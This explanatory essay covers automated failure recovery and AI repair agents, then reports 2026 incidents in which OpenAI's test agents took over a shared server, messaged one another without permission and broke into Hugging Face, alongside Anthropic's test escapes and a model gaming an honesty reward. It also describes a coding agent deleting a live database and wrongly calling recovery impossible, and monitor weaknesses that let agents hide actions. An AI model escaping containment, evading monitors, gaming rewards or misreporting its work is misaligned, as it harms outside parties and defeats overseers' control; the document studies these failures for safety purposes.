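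Candea and Fox argue that when recovery disrupts service this little, an automatic manager can restart a suspect component before confirming that it is faulty, because leaving a faulty component running may do more harm than restarting a healthy one. Suppose a restart interrupts service for one second and a faulty component would otherwise cause five minutes of errors. Under the threshold model, the manager should restart the component if doing so has more than a 1 in 300 chance of helping.

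A year later, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*, tested the idea on an online auction system. A microreboot restarts one component and leaves the rest of the program running. It fixed most of the failures that a full reboot fixed, was about ten times faster, and lost about a tenth as much work.

The method requires components to keep important data somewhere else and requests to be safe to repeat. Suppose the shop's refund program restarts just after sending a customer $40 but before recording the payment. It will send another $40 unless each refund carries a unique number and the payment software ignores numbers it has already processed. Candea and Fox also warn that programs resending their requests can overload a component that is still recovering, which can start a retry storm.

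### Restarts in a crowded system

Many online services now consist of hundreds or thousands of small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, argues that this has made simple restarts unsafe. In records from Alibaba, the median restart of a single microservice would affect eight microservices, and the worst would affect 177. R, the harm of a needless remedy, therefore depends on which microservice the agent restarts and what else is using it at the time.

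Bindschaedler limits his AI agents to seven actions: restarting a service, diverting traffic away from it, bringing the traffic back, cutting off an unstable dependency, limiting incoming requests, changing capacity and restoring an earlier configuration. Each action is *typed*, meaning that it comes with a declared way to repeat, reverse or make up for it.

A program that uses no AI first works out from recent requests which services depend on each other and in what order they should restart. One agent then diagnoses the failure, and another writes a plan. A small trusted program checks the plan, rejecting any action that is irreversible or affects services outside the permitted group and giving the reason. The planning agent can then try again, up to three times. A third agent reviews the accepted plan before the trusted program carries it out.

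Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if response times or errors became more than 10 percent worse for over 30 seconds:

| What the agent could do | Harmful in simulation | Harmful in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Run any command | 77 of 100 incidents | 27 of 30 |
| Use only the seven checked actions | 24 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Use the checked actions, with a reviewing agent | 4 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

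The live tests used an application of ten services with light traffic. No harm occurred in 50 incidents, but the true rate of harm could still be as high as 7 percent. The agents also ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, so a newer model with unrestricted commands might do far less damage than shown in the first row. The checks also depend on how complete the records are. When the records covered half of all requests, they included only 46 percent of the connections between services, so the program could approve restarting a service without accounting for others that depended on it.

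The agents did little to speed up recovery. Kubernetes, the standard software for running microservices, restarts many failed services automatically in about ten seconds. The agents took about 23 seconds to do the same, because the language model needed 13 seconds to produce a plan. For services that receive traffic from outside, the agents were slightly faster, at 73 seconds compared with 75. It would make sense to let the automatic restart run first and call the agents only if it fails.

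### Undoing a change that does not work

Stratus, a repair agent presented in December 2025, is free to choose its commands and can undo them. According to Bindschaedler, it relies on snapshots of the system's state and an undo-and-retry rule, with a guarantee that its designers call "transactional no-regression". This guarantee is meant to keep a failed repair from leaving the system worse off.

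Such a rule is meant to ensure that the agent is as careful as the calculation for ordering remedies assumes. If the rule works, the agent can try its next idea on the system it started with. But the rule works only for harm that the agent measures and a snapshot can reverse. If the agent restarts the shop's payment software and 300 customers receive a second refund, restoring the old configuration won't bring the money back. An agent that avoids further damage may also still fail to repair anything.

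An agent can also be wrong about what it can undo. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then told him that recovery was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one would be more dangerous, because the agent would set R far too low and act on too little evidence. The shop should therefore keep its backups where the agent can't delete them, and have someone practise restoring them.

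### Ninety simulated failures

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of whether agents need a diagnosis. Some of the team also built Stratus. The researchers created 90 problems by running applications such as a hotel booking site with simulated users and then introducing faults, from a wrong network port to a failing disk.

The agent could read measurements and logs and run commands on the live system. It first submitted a diagnosis in words, then tried to repair the system and announced when it had finished. Each agent attempted every problem three times without distractions and three times with *noise*, meaning two brief, unrelated disturbances every five minutes.

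A language model graded each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had found the right component, what was wrong with it and how far the effects reached. A diagnosis needed seven yeses to pass. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A repair passed if the state of the system showed that the fault was gone and the application was healthy again.

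In each cell of this table, the first figure is without noise and the second is with it:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Repair after a correct diagnosis | Repair after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 89% / 77% | 62% / 44% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 68% / 70% | 22% / 25% |
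| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 84% / 86% | 54% / 60% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 76% / 78% | 35% / 39% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and AI companies have released stronger ones since, so the best agents probably have higher success rates now. The relation between diagnosis and repair may hold for longer than these success rates do.

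Without noise, between a sixth and a third of each agent's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found two common ways this happened. Either the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that usually helps, or it saw that the failure persisted, dropped its first theory and tried something else. Even after a correct diagnosis, the agents failed to repair the system in 11 to 32 percent of runs.

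Stratus and Claude Code are useful to compare because both used Sonnet 4.6. Without noise, Stratus diagnosed fewer failures correctly than Claude Code but repaired slightly more, and Clark and colleagues attribute the extra repairs to undo-and-retry. Stratus attempted 3.8 repairs on average after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. With noise, it made only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its success rate in those cases fell from 62 to 44 percent. Perhaps some of the brief disturbances ended just after an attempted repair and made it look successful, as the intermittent recoveries at Cloudflare could have done, but the published figures can't confirm this.

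### Whether the diagnosis made the difference

Repairs succeeded 25 to 46 percentage points more often after a correct diagnosis than after a wrong one. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that diagnosis guides the repair. It probably does, but the gap overstates the effect, because some problems are hard both to diagnose and to repair.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones, and that the diagnosis has no influence at all on the repair:

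| Problems | Correct diagnoses | Chance of repair, whatever the diagnosis | Repairs after a correct diagnosis | Repairs after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 54 | 90% | 48.6 of 54 | 5.4 of 6 |
| 40 hard | 8 | 30% | 2.4 of 8 | 9.6 of 32 |
| All 100 | 62 | | 51 of 62, or 82% | 15 of 38, or 39% |

The result is a gap of 43 points, close to the one for Codex, although the diagnosis made no difference to any repair.

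SREGym's own figures contain a hint of this. Thirteen of its problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as hardware faults and several faults at once. The published percentages imply these counts for the 39 runs without noise:

| Agent and model | Repairs after a correct diagnosis | Repairs after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 13 | 16 of 26 |
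| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 15 | 18 of 24 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 29 |

For the two agents that used Sonnet 4.6, a correct diagnosis made no visible difference to whether a repair succeeded. All three agents made most of their successful repairs without a correct diagnosis. But in the runs with noise, success rates with and without a correct diagnosis differed for all three, and the samples are too small to show whether diagnosis helps. A better test would give the agent the correct diagnosis in a random half of the runs and compare repairs of the same problem.

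In some runs, a wrong diagnosis did lead to a wrong remedy. In one problem, a bad setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. The agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and decided that a network rule, which did not exist, was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. It proposed remedies for that rule and never restarted the programs, although a restart was part of the actual cure. It might have tried a restart if it had not settled on a diagnosis.

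Some diagnoses also fail the checklist even though they were good enough to act on. An agent that found only one of two causes could fail the checklist and still know which remedy to apply. If a diagnosis only has to predict what a remedy will do, some of those that failed were partly right.

In SREGym, the agents ran between 19 and 28 commands to inspect the system before they changed anything. Most of Kerstholt's students also sought information first, but the rules of SREGym encouraged the agents to do so. The results can't show whether the agents should have acted sooner, because the task calls for a diagnosis first and the harm done in the meantime isn't counted.

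### Seizing on the first anomaly

Noise reduced the share of correct diagnoses for every agent, by about 10 percentage points for all but the weakest. Clark and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause and stop looking. This is a bad habit because complex systems, in Cook's view, always contain several flaws, so there will nearly always be an anomaly to find.

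In one problem, the customer-facing part of an online shop was missing a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected that part in any run. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, while Claude Code blamed the tool that records each request's path. In another problem, a database had the wrong password, and a program that depended on it kept crashing. The agents could see that the program reached the database over the network but failed to connect properly, which suggests a login problem. One agent mentioned the password command several times but then blamed a shortage of memory.

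At the software conference QCon London in 2026, Anthropic engineer Alex Palcuie made a related criticism of his company's model, Claude, saying that it confuses correlation with cause. This is one engineer's judgment, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault. The mistake could be expensive in the shop. Each wrong refund would add to the payment software's load, so the load would rise along with the losses. An agent that mistook the load for the cause of the losses might add capacity, which would let the wrong refunds go out faster.

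Researchers have tried to correct the habit by checking the agent's reasoning. *STAR* (Wang, Liao and Wu, 2026) divides a diagnosis into gathering evidence, listing hypotheses, tracing causes and reaching a decision. The system checks, for example, whether the agent settled on one explanation too early and whether the supposed cause came before its effect. It then looks for the earliest stage whose correction improves the whole diagnosis, and redoes the diagnosis from there. Wang, Liao and Wu report that this repaired most wrong diagnoses within one or two rounds.

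Another approach is to let the agent report that it is unsure of the cause. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of competing explanations, with the evidence for and against each, and may end by asking for more evidence. On 66 real incidents, it scored 57.7 for the quality of its final answers, compared with 51.0 for a version without this record, and reached a conclusion in 62 cases instead of 65. A report of uncertainty is useful to an operator because it gives her a reason to choose a generic mitigation over a specific repair. But the system also took 141 seconds longer on average, which would cost the shop about $235 in wrong refunds if the operator waited for it before acting.

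### Failing disks and failures that sustain themselves

The agents did worst when the cause was in the hardware. In one SREGym problem, a disk sometimes failed to read files, and the databases on that machine crashed. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried the problem three times without noise. No diagnosis scored above 0.22, and the pass mark was 0.78. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy use or the application's error handling. They never suggested checking the disk, although the databases reported input and output errors.

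If a good copy of the data existed, an agent could have limited this harm by moving the databases to another machine, even without knowing that the disk was at fault. Restarting them on the same machine would have exposed them to the same disk. The agent would therefore have needed a little diagnosis to choose between these two generic mitigations, because it had to know that the trouble was confined to one machine.

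Metastable failures were difficult in a different way. Clark and colleagues created one by combining a high load with a setting that made programs give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power then set off a retry storm. In such failures, the agents usually found the bad setting in the application but missed the limit on computing resources that had left the system vulnerable. Codex found the limit once, but in that case it dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the setting and the limit combined to cause the failure.

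Agents sometimes ended these failures anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services, which cleared the backlog of retries. In some cases the resource limit remained, so the system may still have been vulnerable to the next surge.

### What counts as a repair

A test that is too simple can make an agent look better than it is. In ITBench, which Jha, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, agents also have to end failures in a live system. Clark and colleagues, citing the Stratus paper, warn that a script that only restarts programs in a loop can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems. The restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect.

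Whether this is cheating depends on how it affects users. The script has achieved nothing if they still see errors after the alert clears. But if the service works for them as long as the restarts continue, the script has mitigated the failure without resolving it, which may be the right thing to do until an engineer is available. A test that checks only the alert can't distinguish these two outcomes.

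SREGym avoids the problem by checking that the fault itself is gone. But an agent that restored service by moving traffic away from a faulty component would then fail, although Google tells its engineers to do this first. What SREGym calls mitigation is closer to resolution, so its figures may underrate agents that limit the harm and leave the repair for later.

Clark and colleagues did not compare the agents with a plain restart script. This would have been a useful baseline, because restarts and related commands made up 29 to 40 percent of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made. Without it, the comparison can't show how much of the agents' success came from reasoning about the failure and how much came from restarts, which Candea and Fox would have applied automatically.

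### Matching the remedy to the fault

The best case for some diagnosis before acting comes from AI agents whose tools fail. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) studies the *orchestrator*, the software that manages an agent's calls to tools such as a search engine or a customer database. Many orchestrators retry after any failure. Babu and Agrawal's version first classifies the fault, then chooses a matching remedy. For example, it waits and retries if a tool was too slow, but looks for newer documents if the information was out of date.

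The orchestrator completed 98.8 percent of tasks, compared with 94.5 percent for plain retrying and 93.8 percent for replanning the whole task. When faults were most frequent, the orchestrator completed 97.3 percent and plain retrying completed 86.7 percent. Removing the step that classified faults eliminated most of the orchestrator's advantage.

However, the experiment's design favours diagnosis. Babu and Agrawal wrote the 100 tasks, simulated the tools, chose the faults and decided which remedy suited each one. They acknowledge that this may have helped their method. Most faults also produced a clear signal, so classifying them was far easier than finding a bad disk beneath a database. When a real language model used the simulated tools in a small test, all three methods completed every task.

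The paper describes the methods as facing matched faults, but when a fault occurred depended partly on which method was being tested, so the methods may not have faced exactly the same ones. With 1,800 runs for each method, this is unlikely to explain a four-point difference.

More useful than the headline figures is a comparison in which each method could make only a fixed number of recovery attempts. The table gives the share of tasks that each method failed to complete:

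| Attempts allowed | Matched remedy | Planning again | Plain retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

One remedy matched to the failure did about as well as two plain retries, and with five attempts the difference between the two approaches almost disappeared. An agent looking up a delivery date can therefore try again, since another attempt takes little effort and does no harm. An agent paying a refund may get only one safe attempt, so it should find out what went wrong before making that attempt.

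Neither approach helps if the agent doesn't notice the failure. In a separate experiment, the tools sometimes returned plausible but wrong answers with no error message. Methods that didn't check their answers passed on a wrong one in 13 to 18 percent of tasks. Adding a verifier reduced this to zero, but the verifier judged answers by the benchmark's own criteria for success. The shop's agent would have no such criteria to check against. In the example, all the wrong refunds looked like ordinary payments until someone in accounts checked the dates.

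## Stopping AI work in 2026, and the rules on evidence and reporting

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their own work, usually before they could explain their models' behaviour. The shop's operator loses little more than some good refunds if she switches off her refund agent, but a company that stops training a model leaves expensive computers idle and may fall behind its competitors. It also has to decide when to start again, which takes more diagnosis than stopping does.

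### Two early chances to stop

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet, and it ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were misusing a shared server, partly to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

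A hacking test is supposed to look like an attack, so the alert was weaker evidence than it would have been elsewhere. But stopping one run does little harm. Suppose the lost time does 1 unit of harm and an escape would do 500. Under the threshold model, the staff should have stopped the run if they put the chance of an escape above 1 in 501. The agents were already doing things the test did not allow, so a lower estimate would have been hard to justify.

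On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then deployed a rebuilt server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents reached the internet through a different weakness.

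The repair was too specific, like Knight Capital's in 2011. OpenAI had correctly identified how the agents took over the server, but the people in charge of incident response did not yet know that agents were organising themselves through messages. Nor had anyone dealt with the reason for the attacks. An outside study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026), so closing one route left them with the same reason to look for another.

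### From Hugging Face's disclosure to containment

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about another ExploitGym run, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which limited some of the harm before it knew who the attacker was.

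OpenAI first shut down ExploitGym, cut research jobs off from outside networks and paused its frontier models wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let jobs resume one at a time. By 23 July it had also locked away the internal research model that had done most of the damage and the rest of that model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and the models derived from it, but four days later it found one more version still running. Starting with a broad stop and then narrowing it is sensible when the stop is easy to reverse and nobody yet knows how far the problem extends.

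| Period | What OpenAI knew | What it stopped | What continued | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken control of a shared server | The server and cyber tests | Other research, on a rebuilt server | Repairs to the known weaknesses |
| From 20 July | Its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | ExploitGym, jobs that could run code or reach the internet, and later all use of the main model involved | Jobs without those abilities | A separate decision on each job |
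| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents had caused the break-in, and Astra, an upcoming model, might be capable of serious cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests, under stricter controls | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | New safety and security requirements |
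| 11 days to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests in which agents attacked OpenAI's own defences | Repairs to the weaknesses those tests found |

### What ended the August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause and said that the company's largest run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says only that the company did so after the new requirements were in place, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

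In an experiment reported in the same post, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they attacked the systems around the test instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had taken part in the July attack, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI does not give the number of tests, so readers can't judge how close to zero Astra's true rate is. After 100 tests without an attempt, for example, it could still be as high as about 3 percent. Even a low rate would matter, because July's ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents.

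METR and Redwood published their findings two days before the restart, but they had not checked whether restarting was safe. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The study did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs or the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI therefore relied on its own judgment of the repairs when it decided to restart.

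### The September pause

On about 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, OpenAI stopped again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents' unexpected behaviour on US government websites. OpenAI later gave another trigger, a research model that had gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. The Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses.

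OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October and explained why three weeks later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Teams of AI agents had attacked the company's defences and found ways out, which engineers then closed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that no route to the internet remained that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. Routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect could still have remained. Outsiders could not examine the evidence before training restarted.

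Independent checks on OpenAI's other safeguards were also incomplete. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood had found weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two organisations had not verified this.

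OpenAI also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. This is a generic mitigation, but it protects outsiders only if the isolation works. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that OpenAI had not said what improvements would justify restoring access.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

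OpenAI's most useful change may be a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue work after a warning. If its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not have been enough under the new rule.

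This limits diagnosis but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so people might take an hour to stop the work. In July, the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator access across several groups of machines. An hour would have been short enough to stop them in time, but it could be too long with faster agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it worked this out afterwards.

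Carrying out a decision to stop AI work now takes little time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in a Russian-language news outlet, describes a central system at OpenAI that can halt any research job within 35 seconds. The monitoring model can trigger a halt without waiting for staff. If the central system breaks down, it blocks every request to the models until it is working again.

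How much harmless work the rule interrupts depends on how often alarms are false, which OpenAI has not published. Staff who pause harmless work every day will be tempted to clear alarms too quickly. Reviewers at Anthropic made a similar mistake when they dismissed some automatic warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept the tasks in use for longer.

### Anthropic's pauses

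OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a test environment run by another company. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside companies' cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier *training environments*, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. By 31 August, both kinds of cyber test were running again and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some of the riskier environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand or install a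 better monitor.

Anthropic knew early that the immediate cause was open internet access, which let Claude reach real systems. It restarted the tests before it had established why Claude carried on. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they may have kept believing that their targets were simulated. Anthropic's conditions for restarting were about containment. Its own tests needed stronger isolation and a monitor that could block an escape attempt in real time, and outside testers had to commit to a list of safety practices.

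Working in this order was reasonable, because a monitor that blocks escapes is useful whether a model is reckless or confused. But the monitor can block only what it detects. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own cyber tests and handled the restart more openly. When it paused its most dangerous tests, it named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter internet controls, monitoring during each test, and a review of how it designed the tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports on each change and says that most testing could resume. The institute still judged its own work, but everyone knew beforehand which changes to look for. A company that promises to resume when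 it is "confident" can relax its standard without anyone noticing.

### Looking for a known-good model

Companies save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, so that they can return to an earlier version. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun writing notes to a reviewer who did not exist and earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, and changed the tasks that had led to them.

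That rollback was easy because the habits were visible and recent. OpenAI had a harder problem in July, because its research model had trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. The first such message dates from 12 May, so a checkpoint from before then would have been about two months old. Even that one might not have been safe, since an agent had written an unauthorised file to the server as early as 20 April. Developers can know that a checkpoint is good only if they have a test that distinguishes good models from bad ones, and Anthropic's admission about its own tests suggests that such tests are still unreliable.

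Faults in a model also carry over to models derived from it, so OpenAI was right to stop the derived models as well. The problem affected more than one model. On 19 July, a different research model from the same family as Astra used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator control of OpenAI's server.

If a company has no version of a model that it can trust, it can keep the model and restrict what the model can access. OpenAI did this when it locked its research model's weights (the parameters set by training) in restricted storage instead of deleting them.

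### Studying a model that has misbehaved

Keeping the model makes it possible to study the failure. Anthropic went further and created a faulty model on purpose, using 80 real training environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. The same model without this training behaved much better, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

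This comparison is better evidence about a cause than any of the incident reports, because Anthropic changed one thing and compared the results. It shows that rewarding a model for cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in July. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

A company that stopped every use of its models would have learned none of this, and it could not have run the September tests in which OpenAI's agents found ways through OpenAI's defences. But those tests found real weaknesses in an environment that engineers had just strengthened, so a company can't assume that its attempts to contain a study have worked. It should be able to name a result that would change its decision, use simulated targets where possible and have someone ready to stop the experiment.

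Investigating a failure can also take longer than the companies paused. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that it could take weeks or months to investigate fully, including finding which training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation. OpenAI paused once for two weeks and once for 11 days, so for a time it had to rely on containment.

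### Too late, too narrow or unnecessary

Many critics think OpenAI acted too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signals the company missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes a similar criticism from a security professional's perspective. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The criticism seems fair, since the 27 June decision was poor even given what the staff knew that day.

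Others objected to how little outsiders could examine. Fortune noted that OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to a short period. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR, however, says that OpenAI was forthcoming, invited METR's staff back twice and provided more records when they asked, although OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

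It would have been rash to treat the fault as belonging to one model, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in and a relative of Astra took control of the server on 19 July. A sceptic could still argue that the August pause was too broad, and that OpenAI needed only to repair its test environment and lock up one model, without delaying others. The sceptic could point out that, by OpenAI's own account, Astra had no part in the break-in, and that OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it.

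A more general objection is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it withdrew an earlier promise to pause training if its models became too capable to control. In November, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research continued, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security.

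Neither company has published what its pauses cost. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Suppose a two-week pause costs $200 million and another break-in would do $2 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $500 million. The pause is worthwhile overall if it makes another break-in at least 10 percentage points less likely. But the company pays for the whole pause, while much of the harm falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face. If the company counts only its own losses, it will pause only if that makes a break-in at least 40 points less likely. This is one argument for laws requiring companies to tell someone else what has happened.

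### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A company must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident is widespread or has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A company that hasn't finished its diagnosis by the deadline must still report, but it may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

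These duties will have little effect for some time. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should take effect when those rules do.

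The models in the July incidents were general-purpose models, which come under other rules:

| Rules | Who they apply to | Deadline for the first report | If the cause is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it, for their most capable models | 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
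| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short description is enough, and the developer may amend it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | The deadline does not wait for a finding on the cause |

All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that fails to recognise one has longer to report it. OpenAI told the public about the break-in on 21 July, a day after it made the connection and well within the EU code's five days. But it had known since 5 July that agents had taken control of one of its servers. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and if the code covers a model used only for research, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

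California's law might not have required a report. Most of its categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this category covers agents that hid their actions during a hacking test.

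### Whether a rollback needs permission

Paragraph 6 of Article 73 could affect whether a company diagnoses or responds first. After reporting a serious incident, the company must investigate without delay. But it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Suppose a bank's AI system starts rejecting nearly every loan application from one ethnic group the day after an update. The bank built the system itself, so it is the provider. Rolling back the update would alter the system and could make the fault harder to study. Does the bank have to leave the system running?

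The ban almost certainly doesn't apply to this rollback, because it covers investigations and the purpose of the rollback is to stop the harm. The paragraph that contains the ban also requires corrective action, and under Article 20, providers must immediately correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the Act's rules. Even where the ban does apply, the bank only has to inform the authorities first. It doesn't have to wait for their approval, so it could send a two-sentence message and start the rollback a minute later.

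The difficult case is a change that serves both diagnosis and response, as when the bank's engineers undo earlier changes one at a time to find which one caused the rejections. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting form, in September 2025, but the safest course follows from the wording of the law. The engineers should save the faulty version, its settings and its records, tell the authorities what they are about to change, and then change it. If an investigator can run the faulty version later, the rollback has probably not affected the evaluation of the causes.

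### Keeping evidence that agents can change

The rules give less detail on evidence than on deadlines. The EU code calls for companies to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. SP 800-61 revision 3 (2025), voluntary guidance on cyber incidents from NIST, the US standards agency, advises responders to record their own actions, collect data about the incident and protect the integrity of both. The previous version, from 2012, listed the need to preserve evidence, the likely damage and the loss of service among the factors in choosing how to contain an attack. It treated lost evidence as one harm among several, as L does in the threshold model.

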